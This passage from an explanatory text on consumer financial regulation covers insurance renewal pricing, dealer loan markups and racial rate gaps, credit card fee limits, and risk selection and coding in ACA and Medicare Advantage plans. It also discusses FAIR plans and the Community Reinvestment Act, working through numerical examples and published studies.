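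The price limit alone would not stop an insurer from charging more to people who are insensitive to price. In the earlier calculation, the insurer's most profitable price was £1,300 for Omar and £1,050 for Nina. If the insurer would also quote Omar £1,300 as a new customer, the limit allows it to charge him that much at renewal. Competition for new customers protects him, because they have usually just compared quotes and an insurer that quotes too much will not win their business. The broader ban on discrimination by tenure and the fair value rules may also apply, but they require judgment that a simple comparison of two prices avoids.

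Insurers can also use several brands or versions of a product. A company using what the FCA calls *brand cycling* attracts customers to a cheap brand, later raises that brand's prices for everyone, and starts again with another brand. With *tiered pricing*, a company might rename its £600 policy "Silver" and sell new customers a "Bronze" policy with slightly less cover for £540. Existing customers would still pay £600, the same price as new customers who choose Silver. The FCA says it must judge such strategies case by case because a company may have good reasons to offer a basic policy.

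### What customers got for the price

The comparison website Go.Compare reported that the number of basic "essentials" car policies almost tripled after the rule began. Chan and colleagues did not find insurers removing common features from their policies, but a quarter of the companies in their sample did not sell essentials policies. Household budgets were tight at the time, which could explain the demand for cheaper cover.

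Average claim payments stayed roughly stable, and maximum payouts on home policies rose for long-standing customers. But motor insurers increased the *compulsory excess*, the part of a claim that the customer must pay. A £50 increase would cost a driver who claims once every ten years an average of £5 a year, compared with a saving of £6.63. The researchers could not tell whether the rule caused the increase in excesses.

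The rule was also supposed to save people the trouble of switching. Between 2020 and 2022, the share of customers who left their insurer fell from 26 to 25 percent in home insurance and rose from 39 to 40 percent in motor insurance. Recent customers left a little more often and long-standing ones a little less, as the FCA had predicted. The evaluation did not measure the savings from easier and less frequent switching, but it keeps the forecast of about £1 billion.

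### Did vulnerable customers gain?

Long-standing customers gained relative to new ones, but the FCA could not say whether vulnerable people gained overall. The winners could include wealthy people who had not bothered to shop around as well as people who were unable to, and the losers could include people on low incomes who had relied on introductory prices as well as confident bargain hunters. Before the rule took effect, some insurers and others warned the FCA that young drivers and low-income customers might pay more. The FCA accepted that prices could rise for people who regularly switched, but argued that the old introductory prices were often too low to last.

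Chan and colleagues said the question was outside the scope of their evaluation because they had data on policies, not on individual consumers' characteristics. But the companies had supplied each policyholder's date of birth and full postcode. The FCA could have used these to compare price changes between younger and older people and between richer and poorer neighborhoods, even without knowing anyone's income or health.

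### Ireland and Australia

Ireland banned price walking in home and car insurance in July 2022 but let insurers keep introductory discounts. From the second renewal onward, an insurer may not charge a customer more than it would charge an equivalent customer renewing for the first time. An insurer could charge €440 in the first year and €540 in every later year, if the customer's risk and the insurer's general prices stayed the same. The rule stops the price from climbing further for customers who stay, but they could still save by switching every year, and those who never switch still pay for other people's discounts.

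Australia's financial regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, sued two subsidiaries of the insurer IAG in August 2023, alleging that they had promised loyalty discounts to home insurance customers after using a model to set higher starting premiums for those likely to renew. For example, an insurer might raise a $1,000 premium to $1,100, then take off 10 percent for loyalty. The customer would pay $990, saving $10 instead of $100. IAG denied misleading anyone. The case concerned what the companies told customers, so it did not directly challenge charging loyal customers more. Under the UK rule, a regulator could ignore the advertised discount and check whether a new customer would have paid less than $990.

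## Capping loan markups and credit card charges

In American car lending, a dealership employee often sets the final interest rate by deciding case by case how much to add to the lender's rate. Regulators have tried to restrict that discretion since 2013. Earlier, in 2009, Congress limited credit card fees and stopped card issuers from freely raising rates on existing customers.

### How a dealer sets the interest rate

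Suppose Daniel chooses a more expensive car and applies at the dealership to borrow $25,000 over 60 months. The dealer sends his application to a lender, which agrees to lend at 6 percent, the *buy rate*. Daniel never sees this rate. The dealer offers him 7 percent, and the extra percentage point is the *dealer markup*. If he accepts, the dealer sells the loan to the lender within a few days.

| | At the buy rate of 6% | With a one-point markup |
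|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment | $483.32 | $495.03 |
| Total interest over 60 months | $3,999 | $4,702 |

The markup costs Daniel $703, which the dealer and the lender split under a contract. If the dealer's share is 70 percent, the dealer gets about $490 and the lender about $210.

About 80 percent of American car loans are *indirect*, meaning they are arranged through a dealer, according to the Chicago Fed's *Evidence of Racial Discrimination in the $1.4 Trillion Auto Loan Market* (2023), in which the economist Jonathan Lanning summarizes his own research. Lenders typically cap the markup that dealers add to the interest rate at 2 to 2.5 percentage points. Dealers do not have to disclose the markup, and many lenders discourage them from doing so.

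Lenders often limit or forbid dealer markups on loans to people with poor credit, which tend to be the hardest loans to arrange. This weakens the argument that the markup pays dealers for finding a loan, so they can earn more when a loan takes more work.

Dealer markups can differ by race even when no written rule requires it. The lender may use the same formula to calculate every customer's buy rate, and its contract with the dealer sets one markup limit for all customers. But dealers may charge the maximum more often to some customers than to others. For example, if dealers add the full 2 points to half of Black customers' loans and 40 percent of white customers' loans, and nothing to the rest, the average markup is 1.0 point for Black customers and 0.8 points for white customers.

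Lanning found almost exactly this gap in millions of loans from 2008 to 2013. Black borrowers paid an average markup 0.21 points higher than white borrowers, and Hispanic borrowers paid 0.18 points more. The most common markup was zero for white borrowers and 2 points for Black borrowers. Credit scores and loan sizes did not explain the difference. Bargaining skill did not seem to explain it either, since Black and white customers paid nearly the same prices for the same vehicle in the same area. The gap varied by region. Black borrowers paid 0.40 points more in Alabama, Kentucky, Mississippi and Tennessee, but 0.12 points less in the Pacific states.

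Lanning had to estimate borrowers' race from their names and addresses. The loans came from CFPB investigations, so the lenders may not have been typical.

### The CFPB's cases

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 exempts most car dealers from the CFPB's authority, so the bureau pursued the lenders. In a March 2013 bulletin, it warned them that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act applied to indirect loans even when a dealer set the final rate. The bureau treated the lender's policy of letting dealers choose the markup, and rewarding them for it, as the cause of the disparity.

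The bureau and the Justice Department then reached settlements with four lenders:

| Lender | Date | Amount | Alleged extra interest paid by Black borrowers | New policy on markups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | December 2013 | $98 million | 0.29 points | Monitor dealers' markups or end their discretion |
| Honda | July 2015 | $24 million | 0.36 points | Cap of 1.25 points, or 1 point on loans over 60 months |
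| Fifth Third | September 2015 | $18 million | 0.35 points | Same caps |
| Toyota | February 2016 | Up to $21.9 million | 0.27 points | Same caps, or one of two stricter options |

Ally's total included $80 million for borrowers and $18 million in penalties. The government alleged that Ally's Hispanic borrowers had paid about 0.20 percentage points extra and its Asian and Pacific Islander borrowers about 0.22.

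Toyota had let dealers add up to 2.5 points. The investigation did not find that the company intentionally discriminated, according to Carlton Fields' *CFPB and DOJ Enter Fourth Enforcement Order Against Indirect Auto Lender*. Instead of using the caps, Toyota could set a standard dealer payment in advance and allow reductions only for approved reasons, or remove the dealer's discretion altogether.

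A cap narrows a disparity but doesn't remove its cause. In the example above, if dealers still charged the maximum to the same customers, a limit of 1.25 points would reduce the average markups to 0.625 and 0.5 points, and the gap between them from 0.2 points to 0.125. A flat payment to the dealer would eliminate the gap, because the dealer would earn nothing by raising Daniel's rate.

Dealers called the cases an attempt to get around their exemption from the bureau's authority. They also disputed its estimates of borrowers' race, which neither side could check against actual records.

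In 2018, Congress passed a resolution nullifying the 2013 bulletin under the Congressional Review Act, which also prevents an agency from reissuing substantially the same rule without new legislation. The credit discrimination law did not change, so a lender could still face a claim over its dealers' markups. But the CFPB's 2026 revision of Regulation B rejects the kind of disparate impact claim these cases relied on.

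### Did enforcement narrow the gap?

Butler, Mayer and Weston (2021), in *Racial Discrimination in the Auto Loan Market*, used borrowers' recorded race instead of estimating it. Mortgage lenders report each applicant's race, and credit bureaus record both mortgages and car loans. The researchers matched the two sets of anonymous records on six features of a mortgage, including its size, year and census tract. This gave them the race of about 79,000 people a year from 2005 to 2017.

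The sample included only people who had taken out a mortgage on their own in a metropolitan area between 2010 and 2016. They had better credit than the average American, and the researchers found larger gaps in approval among people with poor credit, so the results may understate the problem in the whole market.

Butler and colleagues found that Black and Hispanic applicants were 1.5 percentage points less likely to get a car loan, after accounting for credit score, debts, income, age, location and other factors. Without the measures of credit quality, the gap would have been 4.5 points. The study treats applicants as approved if they opened a car loan that year, so it counts someone who was refused by one lender but accepted by another as approved, and someone who turned down a bad offer as not approved. The researchers estimated that, because of the gap, minority applicants received over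 80,000 fewer loans a year.

Minority applicants who did borrow paid interest rates 0.70 percentage points higher than similar white borrowers, which cost the average minority borrower $410 in present value. Two further tests checked whether lenders knew of risks missing from the data. The same minority applicants did just as well as white applicants when they sought more credit from card issuers, which mostly use automated systems. And among borrowers with poor credit, minority borrowers were 2.3 percentage points less likely to default on their car loans, whereas hidden risks should have made them more likely to default.

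The researchers measured the effect of enforcement by comparing loans from 2011–2013 with loans from 2014–2017. The unexplained gap in interest rates fell by 58 percent, from 0.84 to 0.35 percentage points. On a loan like Daniel's, that drop is worth about $340. The gap showed no clear downward trend before the CFPB acted, and its largest drop came between 2013 and 2014.

Something else could have changed in 2014, so the researchers also compared counties. The CFPB had targeted indirect lending, which is the main business of finance companies such as Toyota's. The gap fell sharply in the quarter of counties where lenders other than banks had the largest share of car loans, and hardly changed elsewhere. A national fall in prejudice would probably have narrowed the gap in the other counties too.

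This comparison is imperfect because banks also make indirect loans. Fifth Third, one of the four lenders that settled, is a bank. Counties where banks dominated were therefore partly exposed to the same enforcement, so one would expect at least some improvement there.

The size of the fall, 0.49 points, is also puzzling. Eliminating the average markup gap that Lanning measured, about 0.2 points, would account for less than half of it. Errors in estimated race may have made the markup gap look too small. Lenders may also have changed their buy rates, or the estimate of the fall may be too high. Butler and colleagues had to calculate interest rates from monthly payments, which were missing for 29 percent of the loans. The direction of the change is better established than the often-quoted figure of 60 percent.

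Lenders did not appear to respond by refusing more minority applicants. The gap in approvals went from 1.8 to 1.2 points, a change too small to distinguish from chance. If lenders had needed the extra interest to make these loans profitable, a lower markup should have led to more refusals.

But a narrower gap does not prove that minority borrowers paid less than they otherwise would have. A lender that lost income from markups could have raised its buy rate for everyone, and white borrowers would then have paid for part of the improvement. The study's main test measures the difference between the groups, so this would still appear as a success.

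The March 2022 version of the study, retitled *Racial Disparities in the Auto Loan Market*, reports the same main figures. It describes the change as a fall in "unexplained racial differences", while the earlier version called it a reduction in discrimination.

The data end in 2017, so the study cannot show whether the gap widened again after Congress repealed the bulletin. The CFPB later collected loan records for 2018 to 2022 from nine large car lenders and used them to study other subjects, including borrowers who owe more than their cars are worth. Researchers could better test the effect of the repeal by repeating the match between mortgage and credit records for later years.

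### Did dealers raise car prices instead?

A dealer sells Daniel both a car and a loan, and can make up for a smaller profit on one by charging more for the other. Suppose the dealer expects to earn $490 from the markup and takes $300 off the price of the car to win the sale. If a regulator bans the markup and the dealer withdraws the discount, Daniel saves $703 in interest but pays $300 more for the car. He saves $403 overall, ignoring any interest on the extra $300.

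The effect of capping loan markups depends on which price buyers watch more closely. In *Auto Dealer Loan Intermediation*, Grunewald, Lanning and colleagues (2020) found that buyers responded less to finance charges than to the price of the vehicle. A dealer who can set both has reason to advertise a cheap car and recover the money through the loan. The researchers concluded that consumers are better off when dealers cannot choose the interest rate, even though car prices may rise in response. This conclusion relies on a model of how dealers would reset their prices, so it is weaker evidence than car prices recorded before and after the CFPB's settlements would be.

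The average also hides differences between customers. Withdrawing the $300 discount would hurt a buyer who pays cash, or one who had bargained the markup down to zero. The UK renewal rule had a similar effect on people who switched insurers every year to get introductory prices. Lanning found that Black and white customers paid the same prices for the same cars, which suggests that dealers had not been offsetting Black customers' higher markups with larger discounts.

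### The UK's ban on discretionary commission

British dealers and other brokers also earned more when they arranged loans at higher rates. The FCA's *PS20/8* reports that such arrangements were widespread and that many firms broke existing rules on what to tell customers. The FCA banned these arrangements throughout the market from January 28, 2021. It expected the ban to save customers £165 million a year. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, the ban covers any payment from a lender that depends even partly on an interest rate the broker sets or negotiates.

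This rule targeted the broker's conflict of interest, so the FCA could write and enforce it without knowing anyone's race. An examiner can tell from a commission contract whether the payment depends on the interest rate. The British ban applied to all lenders at once, while the American settlements changed the policies of four.

Lenders could still pay commission, as long as it did not depend on the rate. The FCA's *Motor Finance Consumer Redress Scheme Technical Annex 1* (2026) gives averages from a large sample of loans made between 2017 and 2022:

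| Type of commission | Average commission before the ban | Average commission after | Average annual rate before | Average annual rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discretionary | £876 | None | 9.92% | None |
| Flat fee | £233 | £706 | 8.55% | 9.20% |
| Other non-discretionary | £565 | £1,233 | 6.61% | 8.98% |

Lenders that used to pay discretionary commission had to switch to another kind, so the later averages include many loans that would previously have been in the first row. The rise in flat fees therefore does not necessarily mean that each broker charged three times as much. Weighting each type by its share of the sample gives a fairer comparison. On that basis, the average commission on these loans rose from about £670 to £860, while the average rate barely moved, from 9.3 to 9.1 percent.

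Before the ban, loans with discretionary commission cost more than similar loans without it. The FCA compared loans from the same lender in the same year, matching them by features such as size, term, deposit and the borrower's credit score. Rates on the non-discretionary loans were 17 percent lower on average, which is equivalent to a rate of 8.3 percent instead of 10 percent.

If the ban had eliminated this difference and nothing else had changed, the average rate would have fallen by about 1.1 points. It fell by less than 0.2. The ban may have done much less than the matched comparison suggests, or other changes may have hidden its effect. For example, the Bank of England's base rate rose from 0.1 to 3.5 percent between December 2021 and December 2022. The FCA describes the results of its difference-in-differences study of the ban as only indicative. There is therefore little evidence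 that the ban lowered the average cost of a car loan, although there is good evidence that it ended the payments it targeted.

### Compensating earlier borrowers

The ban did not help people who had already borrowed. In March 2026 the FCA announced a compensation scheme for loans made between April 2007 and November 2024, because it said lenders had broken the law by failing to disclose important information. The scheme covers undisclosed discretionary commission, very large commissions, and arrangements that tied a broker to one lender. In *Millions of car finance customers to get payouts this year* (FCA, 2026), the regulator estimated that 12.1 million loans were eligible for an average of about £830 each. If three quarters of eligible customers claimed, lenders would pay them £7.5 billion. Administrative costs would bring the total to £9.1 billion, according to the FCA's *Motor finance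 redress scheme* (2026).

Most people would receive the average of the commission on their loan and an estimate of what they overpaid, plus interest. For loans since April 2014, the estimate assumes that a fair rate would have been 17 percent lower. Suppose a customer borrowed £15,000 for four years at an annual rate of 10 percent, and the broker received £900. At 8.3 percent the customer would have paid £535 less, so they would receive the average of £900 and £535, about £718, before interest. The FCA expects to cap the payment in about a third of cases, so that nobody ends up better off than if the lender had treated them fairly.

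Some lenders argued during the consultation that a discount on the car could make up for a higher interest rate. The FCA left discounts out of its calculation because dealers could have used them to make an expensive loan look attractive. If dealers gave customers cheaper cars in exchange for costlier loans, as Grunewald and colleagues' results imply, the 17 percent figure overstates what some customers lost on the whole purchase.

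Three lenders, owned by Volkswagen, Mercedes-Benz and Crédit Agricole, challenged the scheme before the Upper Tribunal, as did the consumer group Consumer Voice. The tribunal suspended parts of the scheme in July 2026, and lenders do not have to calculate or pay compensation until the case ends. The hearing will run from February 16 to March 3, 2027 (Wraight, 2026, *Tribunal extends motor finance challenge hearing to 3 March with redress suspended*). It had been planned for December or February, and the later date allows for expert evidence and fuller disclosure of the FCA's calculations (Law360, *FCA Motor Finance Scheme Dispute Delayed To February 2027*).

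On November 26 the FCA published a statement about those calculations. The next day, Jervis (2026) reported in *£10 error could delay car finance scandal compensation for millions of drivers* that a mistake in the 17 percent figure could leave some customers underpaid.

### Limits on credit card fees

The Credit Card Accountability Responsibility and Disclosure Act of 2009 (CARD Act) took effect in stages between August 2009 and August 2010. It restricted the kind of delayed charges that card issuers had paired with low introductory rates in mailings to less educated households.

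An issuer may charge a customer for exceeding the credit limit only if the customer has agreed in advance to allow such transactions. Penalty fees must be "reasonable and proportional" to the violation. Regulators initially accepted late fees of up to $25, or $35 for a second late payment within six months. A late fee may not exceed the minimum payment due. In 2024 the CFPB tried to cut the standard late fee to $8 for large issuers, but a federal court in Texas threw out that rule the following year.

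In *Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues (2015) studied 160 million card accounts. The Act covered consumer cards but not small-business cards, so the researchers compared how charges changed on the two. This helps separate the law's effect from the recession's, if the recession affected both kinds of card similarly.

The fee limits reduced the annual cost of borrowing by 1.6 percent of the average balance, and by more than 5.3 percent for customers with credit scores below 660. On a $2,000 balance, these savings would be $32 and more than $106 a year. People with low scores saved more because they had been paying far more in fees relative to what they borrowed.

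Banks had warned that they would have to recover the lost fees by charging higher interest or lending less. Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence of either, and estimated that the Act saved consumers $11.9 billion a year. As an explanation, they suggest that customers had paid little attention to the fees when choosing a card and that competition between issuers was limited. If competition had been strong, issuers would already have spent the fee income on lower interest rates, and would have had to raise those rates once they lost the income.

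The Act's fee limits helped customers whether or not they read their card statements. The Act also required statements to show how much a customer would save by paying off the balance in 36 months instead of making minimum payments. Slightly more people began paying the 36-month amount, but the researchers detected no change in total payments.

### Limits on raising interest rates

Before the Act, an issuer could offer a customer a low rate and raise it later, even on money the customer had already borrowed. Issuers now generally cannot raise a rate during an account's first year. After that, they can charge more on new purchases with 45 days' notice, but the old rate usually still applies to the existing balance. Exceptions include the end of an announced introductory rate, a change in a published index, and a payment at least 60 days late.

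Suppose Grace and Hal look identical when they apply for a card, and each soon owes $1,000. Before the Act, the issuer charges both 15 percent. A year later it learns that Grace is riskier than she appeared, or unlikely to move her balance elsewhere, and raises her rate to 25 percent. Under the Act it has to choose one rate for both at the start, and it picks 19 percent. After the first year, Grace pays $60 a year less than she would have without the Act, and Hal pays $40 more.

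If Hal will borrow at 17 percent but not at 19, he stops using the card. The issuer is left with customers like Grace and may have to raise its opening rate again, which could drive away others like Hal. So whether the Act helped borrowers overall depends on how many people were in Hal's position.

*Private Information and Price Regulation in the US Credit Card Market* (Nelson 2025) estimates that the regulation shrank differences in interest rates between customers by a third. Rates fell for high-risk borrowers and those insensitive to price, and rose for others. Among the safest borrowers with subprime credit scores, more than 30 percent faced rates above what they were willing to pay.

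The average rate that people actually paid still fell, and Nelson found that borrowers as a group gained at every level of credit score. Agarwal and colleagues' finding that interest charges did not rise overall is compatible with some customers paying more, so it is poor evidence that nobody lost.

Part of the gain came out of lenders' profits. The rest came from borrowers keeping their old rates after their finances worsened, which protected them against bad luck. The UK renewal rule stops insurers from charging customers more for staying but still lets them charge more for higher risk, while the CARD Act restricts both practices. As a result, some of the cost of protecting borrowers like Grace falls on people like Hal, who have poor credit scores but would have repaid reliably.

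## Making costly customers worth serving

An insurer that loses money on customers it may not refuse has a reason to make them want to leave.

The Affordable Care Act, whose main parts took effect in 2014, created online marketplaces for Americans who buy their own health insurance. Insurers there must accept everyone who applies, a rule called *guaranteed acceptance*, and may not charge sick people more than healthy ones, a rule called *community rating*. If the annual premium is $4,200 and a customer with heart disease costs $24,000 a year, the insurer loses almost $20,000 a year on that customer.

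### Drug lists that deter patients

The insurer still designs the policy, and sick people compare policies too. *Scope and Incentives for Risk Selection in Health Insurance Markets* describes several ways to make a policy unattractive to them. An insurer can leave out the hospitals that patients with a certain illness prefer, charge high copayments for their drugs, or make them wait for approval.

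Drug coverage is a convenient way for insurers to keep unprofitable patients away, because people with a chronic illness know which drugs they will need. An insurer's *formulary* is its list of covered drugs, sorted into tiers that determine how much the patient pays. *Screening in Contract Design* (Geruso, Layton and Prinz, 2017) tested whether marketplace insurers used formularies this way.

The study used the medical claims of 11.7 million people who had private insurance outside the marketplaces to calculate what a marketplace insurer would have spent on each person and received for them. Besides the premium, the insurer would have received risk adjustment and reinsurance payments. Risk adjustment compensates insurers for enrolling people with higher expected costs. Reinsurance, which ended after 2016, paid part of the bill for very expensive patients.

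| | Patient taking a drug for angina | Patient taking a drug such as Copaxone, for multiple sclerosis |
|---|---|---|
| Annual cost | $24,129 | About $61,000 |
| Premium and transfers | $25,758 | About $47,000 |
| Result for the insurer | $1,629 profit | About $14,000 loss |

The transfers worked for most of the 220 drug classes in the study. But a few groups remained predictably unprofitable. Women taking certain fertility drugs were one such group, because the risk adjustment formula did not include infertility.

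The researchers then compared the formularies of every marketplace plan in 2015 with those of large employers that insure their own workers and do not have the same reason to deter patients. Marketplace plans restricted the drugs used by the least profitable patients more than employer plans did. For the 5 percent of drug classes whose users were least profitable, a marketplace plan was about 30 percentage points more likely to put the drug in an expensive "specialty" tier, require approval first, or not cover it.

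Drug prices do not explain these restrictions well. On average, the drugs that identified a type of patient made up only 6 percent of that patient's medical costs, and insurers also restricted cheap generics when the patients taking them were unprofitable. A patient on a restricted drug could owe more than $1,000 a month until reaching the annual out-of-pocket limit, which was $6,850 in 2016.

An insurer that wanted to treat these patients better would have trouble doing so alone. If it covered multiple sclerosis drugs generously, patients would switch to it from its rivals, and it would lose $14,000 on each. Healthy customers are also worse off, because they cannot buy good coverage for an illness they might develop later.

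*Computational health economics for identification of unprofitable health care enrollees* showed that a combination of machine-learning models could predict from drug data which enrollees would remain unprofitable after risk adjustment. An insurer could use such a model to find patients to avoid, and a regulator could use it to find errors in the payment formula.

### Paying more for sicker customers

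Medicare Advantage is the largest American test of risk adjustment. Medicare insures people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. Members can stay in the traditional program, which pays doctors and hospitals for each service, or join a private Medicare Advantage plan, which receives a fixed sum for each member and keeps whatever it does not spend. In 2025, 55 percent of eligible members were in private plans.

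The government sets the sum with a *risk score*, which is 1 for a person whose expected cost is average. Suppose Walter and Frank are both 73 and live where the payment for an average person is $12,000. Walter is healthy, while Frank has diabetes and heart failure. *Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026), from the health policy research organization KFF, reports that a man like Frank gets 0.396 for his age and sex and 0.638 for his two illnesses. The government divides the total by 1.067, to keep the average score at 1, and then cuts the result by 5.9 percent.

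The table compares the resulting payments with a system that pays the same total but divides it equally. The costs are invented.

| | Walter | Frank |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score after adjustments | 0.349 | 0.912 |
| Plan's expected cost | $4,000 | $10,500 |
| Profit if both payments are $7,567 | $3,567 | −$2,933 |
| Risk-adjusted payment | $4,191 | $10,943 |
| Profit with risk adjustment | $191 | $443 |

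With equal payments, the plan wants Walter and hopes Frank will go elsewhere. With risk adjustment, it has no reason to avoid Frank.

But the government pays the same amount for every man of Frank's age with his diagnoses. Suppose half of these men have mild cases that cost $6,500 a year and half have severe cases that cost $14,500. The plan earns $4,443 on a mild case and loses $3,557 on a severe one. If Frank's case is mild, he is now more profitable than Walter was under equal payments.

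### How Medicare plans responded

Before 2004, Medicare based its payments to private plans mainly on characteristics such as age, sex and county, which explained about 1 percent of the variation in people's spending. The plans attracted people who cost less than these characteristics predicted. The formula introduced in 2004 added about 70 disease groups and explained 11 percent. Insurers can probably predict at least 20 to 25 percent, so they still had an advantage.

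In *How does risk selection respond to risk adjustment?*, Brown, Duggan and colleagues use three imaginary patients to show how the new formula could backfire. The first is healthy and costs the plan 5, the second has cancer in remission and costs 6, and the third is having chemotherapy and costs 13. Attracting a specific patient, for example through advertising, costs the plan another 1 for the healthy patient and 2 for either cancer patient.

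| | Healthy | Cancer in remission | Chemotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal payment | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Plan's profit | 2 | 0 | −7 |
| Risk-adjusted payment | 5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Plan's profit | −1 | 1.5 | −5.5 |

With equal payments, the plan pursues the healthy patient and the government overpays by 3. Risk adjustment leads the plan to pursue the patient in remission instead, which raises the overpayment to 3.5 even though the plan earns less because this patient is harder to find. The result depends on how much costs vary among the sick. If the two cancer patients cost 7 and 12 instead, the overpayment under risk adjustment falls to 2.5.

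Brown and colleagues tested the theory with survey and claims data from 1994 to 2006, comparing people who moved from traditional Medicare to a private plan with people who stayed. Before 2004, those who moved cost $2,847 a year less than those who stayed, and the new formula barely changed that difference. But the movers' risk scores rose, closing about a third of the gap in scores, so Medicare paid more for people who cost about as little as before. Compared with the earlier period, new members' costs were over $1,200 lower relative to what their scores predicted. The researchers found no evidence that overpayments fell, and estimated that they rose by about 9 percent of average Medicare spending per person.

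The study has data on only about 1,500 moves, and Medicare was still phasing in the formula when the data ended. For the next two years, one analysis found just as much selection and another found less. By then Medicare was paying plans more for everyone, which can also make plans less likely to avoid costly patients. If the government adds 20 percent to every risk-adjusted payment in the example, the plan earns 4.8 by accepting all three patients and 3.4 by pursuing the one in remission. The plan stops being selective, but only because the government overpays for the group as a whole.

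Selection is still the larger part of the problem. MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), by the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, projected that the government would spend $76 billion more on private plan members in 2026 than if they were in traditional Medicare. It attributed $57 billion of this to members who cost less than their risk scores predict. Plans may not have sought out all of these members, since people who dislike going to the doctor may also be more willing to accept a plan's restrictions.

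### Adding diagnoses

A plan can also raise a member's score without changing who joins. It may ask members to complete a health questionnaire or conduct a *chart review*, a search of their medical records for conditions that their doctors did not report. Some insurers use AI tools for this. If a chart review shows that Frank also meets the definition of morbid obesity, his score rises to 1.076 and the plan receives $12,911, nearly $2,000 more, even if nobody treats him for it.

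Medicare can overpay a private plan even when the diagnosis is correct. It estimates the cost of each condition from patients in the traditional program, where doctors have less reason to record every diagnosis. If those doctors record obesity mainly when it makes a patient seriously ill, Medicare will pay private plans the cost of a serious case even for patients whose obesity is mild.

Some added diagnoses are wrong. Federal auditors found that two plans, HumanaChoice and UnitedHealthcare of Wisconsin, frequently exaggerated their members' health needs and received almost $180 million too much over two years, as Pifer Parduhn (2026) reported in *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding*.

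Medicare phased in a new formula, called V28, between 2024 and 2026. It removed or narrowed some conditions that private plans recorded unusually often, such as vascular disease. MedPAC estimates that private plans' scores were 14 percent higher than those of similar people in traditional Medicare in 2024, and projects a gap of 10 percent for 2026. The law requires Medicare to cut private plans' scores by at least 5.9 percent, which leaves a gap of about 4 percent, worth $22 billion. (KFF puts MedPAC's figure at $28 billion, but the commission's own report says $22 billion.)

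In the first two years of V28, insurers offset only 17 to 24 percent of the expected loss in payments by reducing benefits or raising members' costs, according to an analysis that KFF cites. They had warned that lower payments would mean worse benefits.

The uniform cut of 5.9 percent is poorly targeted. About 16 percent of members were in plans whose extra coding in 2024 raised scores by less than the cut, so the cut took more from those plans than their extra coding had added. At eight companies, extra coding raised scores by more than 20 percent on average. One proposal would make larger cuts for plans that coded more heavily in the past.

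The latest revision, published in April by the agency that runs Medicare, is narrower. CMS's *2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rate Announcement* (2026) stops counting diagnoses from chart reviews unless the plan can link them to a medical visit, with an exception for people who switch insurers. The agency expects this to reduce payments by 1.53 percent. But only a third of the diagnoses that chart reviews added in 2022 lacked such a link, and insurers could respond by linking more diagnoses to visits.

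The agency also postponed an update to the formula, so the formula will keep using 2018 diagnoses and 2019 spending. Brookings' *Comments on the 2027 Medicare Part C and D Advance Notice* had calculated that even the full set of proposals would narrow the coding gap by only 2.4 percentage points, less than the 4 points remaining.

In November the agency proposed changes to its audits of diagnoses, which it said could recover about $9 billion for each year of payments (EconoTimes' *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal* (2026)). The public can comment until January 19, 2027.

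Despite these problems, the payments have made some very sick people worth enrolling. In 2018, private plans roughly broke even on the medical costs of members with kidney failure, and probably lost money on them after administrative expenses. By 2023, Medicare paid plans 12 percent more than these members' medical costs, and more people with kidney failure were joining. Other people pay much of the cost. MedPAC estimates that the higher payments to private plans add about $175 a year to every Medicare member's premiums, including those of people in the traditional program, who do not receive private plans' extra benefits.

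Guaranteed acceptance also protects people only while an insurer sells a plan where they live. Insurers facing financial pressure cut more Medicare Advantage plans for 2027 (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *Here’s how much insurers are cutting Medicare Advantage plans for 2027*). EconoTimes reported that changes affect about 390,000 members at UnitedHealthcare and about 600,000 at Humana. These members can choose another plan or return to traditional Medicare, the public fallback. Home insurance also has a fallback, but private insurers bear its losses.

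### Pools of last resort

More than 30 states have a *FAIR plan* (Fair Access to Insurance Requirements), which insures homes that ordinary companies have refused. The companies that sell property insurance in the state share the plan's losses according to their size. Most FAIR plans began after the 1968 federal report on insurance in riot-affected cities.

Suppose an insurer with a tenth of the market is allowed to charge only $2,000 a year for a house that costs $3,000 a year to insure. If it keeps the house, it loses $1,000. If it drops the house and the FAIR plan takes it at the same price, the insurer bears a tenth of the loss, or $100, and its competitors bear the rest. Every insurer therefore has a reason to drop such houses. If they all do, each loses about as much as before, but the homeowners are now in the FAIR plan.

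Customers who can't get regular insurance usually get less for their money from a last-resort plan. California's FAIR Plan mainly covers fire and smoke, so homeowners have to buy a second policy to cover theft, liability and most water damage. The plan had about 450,000 policies in September 2024 and more than 600,000 by the middle of 2025.

After the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, the FAIR Plan ran short of money and charged its member insurers $1 billion. The state let them recover up to half of this from their own customers. A homeowner far from any forest could pay a surcharge for houses that their own insurer had declined to cover. The FAIR Plan kept people insured, but it did not reduce insurers' avoidance of risky customers, and it spread the cost to people who had no say.

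### The Community Reinvestment Act

Congress took a different approach to banks with the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977, a response to redlining. The law asks each bank to serve the whole area where it takes deposits, including low- and moderate-income neighborhoods. It does not require any particular loan, and it expects banks to lend prudently. Federal examiners grade each bank's record, and regulators consider the grade when the bank wants to merge or open a branch. A bank that hopes to expand therefore has a reason to make small loans even if they barely cover their costs.

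Ding and Nakamura (2017), in *Don't Know What You Got Till It's Gone*, studied an official boundary change in 2014 that altered which Philadelphia neighborhoods counted under the Act. In those that lost their status, banks subject to the Act made over 10 percent fewer home purchase loans. Other lenders replaced about half of the missing loans, but more of their lending was through a federal program that costs borrowers more. The Act had evidently been causing banks to make loans they would not otherwise have made.

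Some of the additional loans may be riskier. Agarwal, Benmelech and colleagues (2012), in *Did the Community Reinvestment Act (CRA) Lead to Risky Lending?*, found that banks lent about 5 percent more around the time of an examination, and that loans from those periods defaulted about 15 percent more often. If 2 percent of loans would normally default, 2.3 percent of these would. The increase is small, but the duty to lend does not help a borrower who then loses a home.

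The Act's main weakness is that it covers only banks, while companies that take no deposits now make most American mortgages. Regulators wrote a new grading system in 2023, but a Texas court blocked it in 2024, and the regulators proposed withdrawing it in July 2025.

### California's bargain with home insurers

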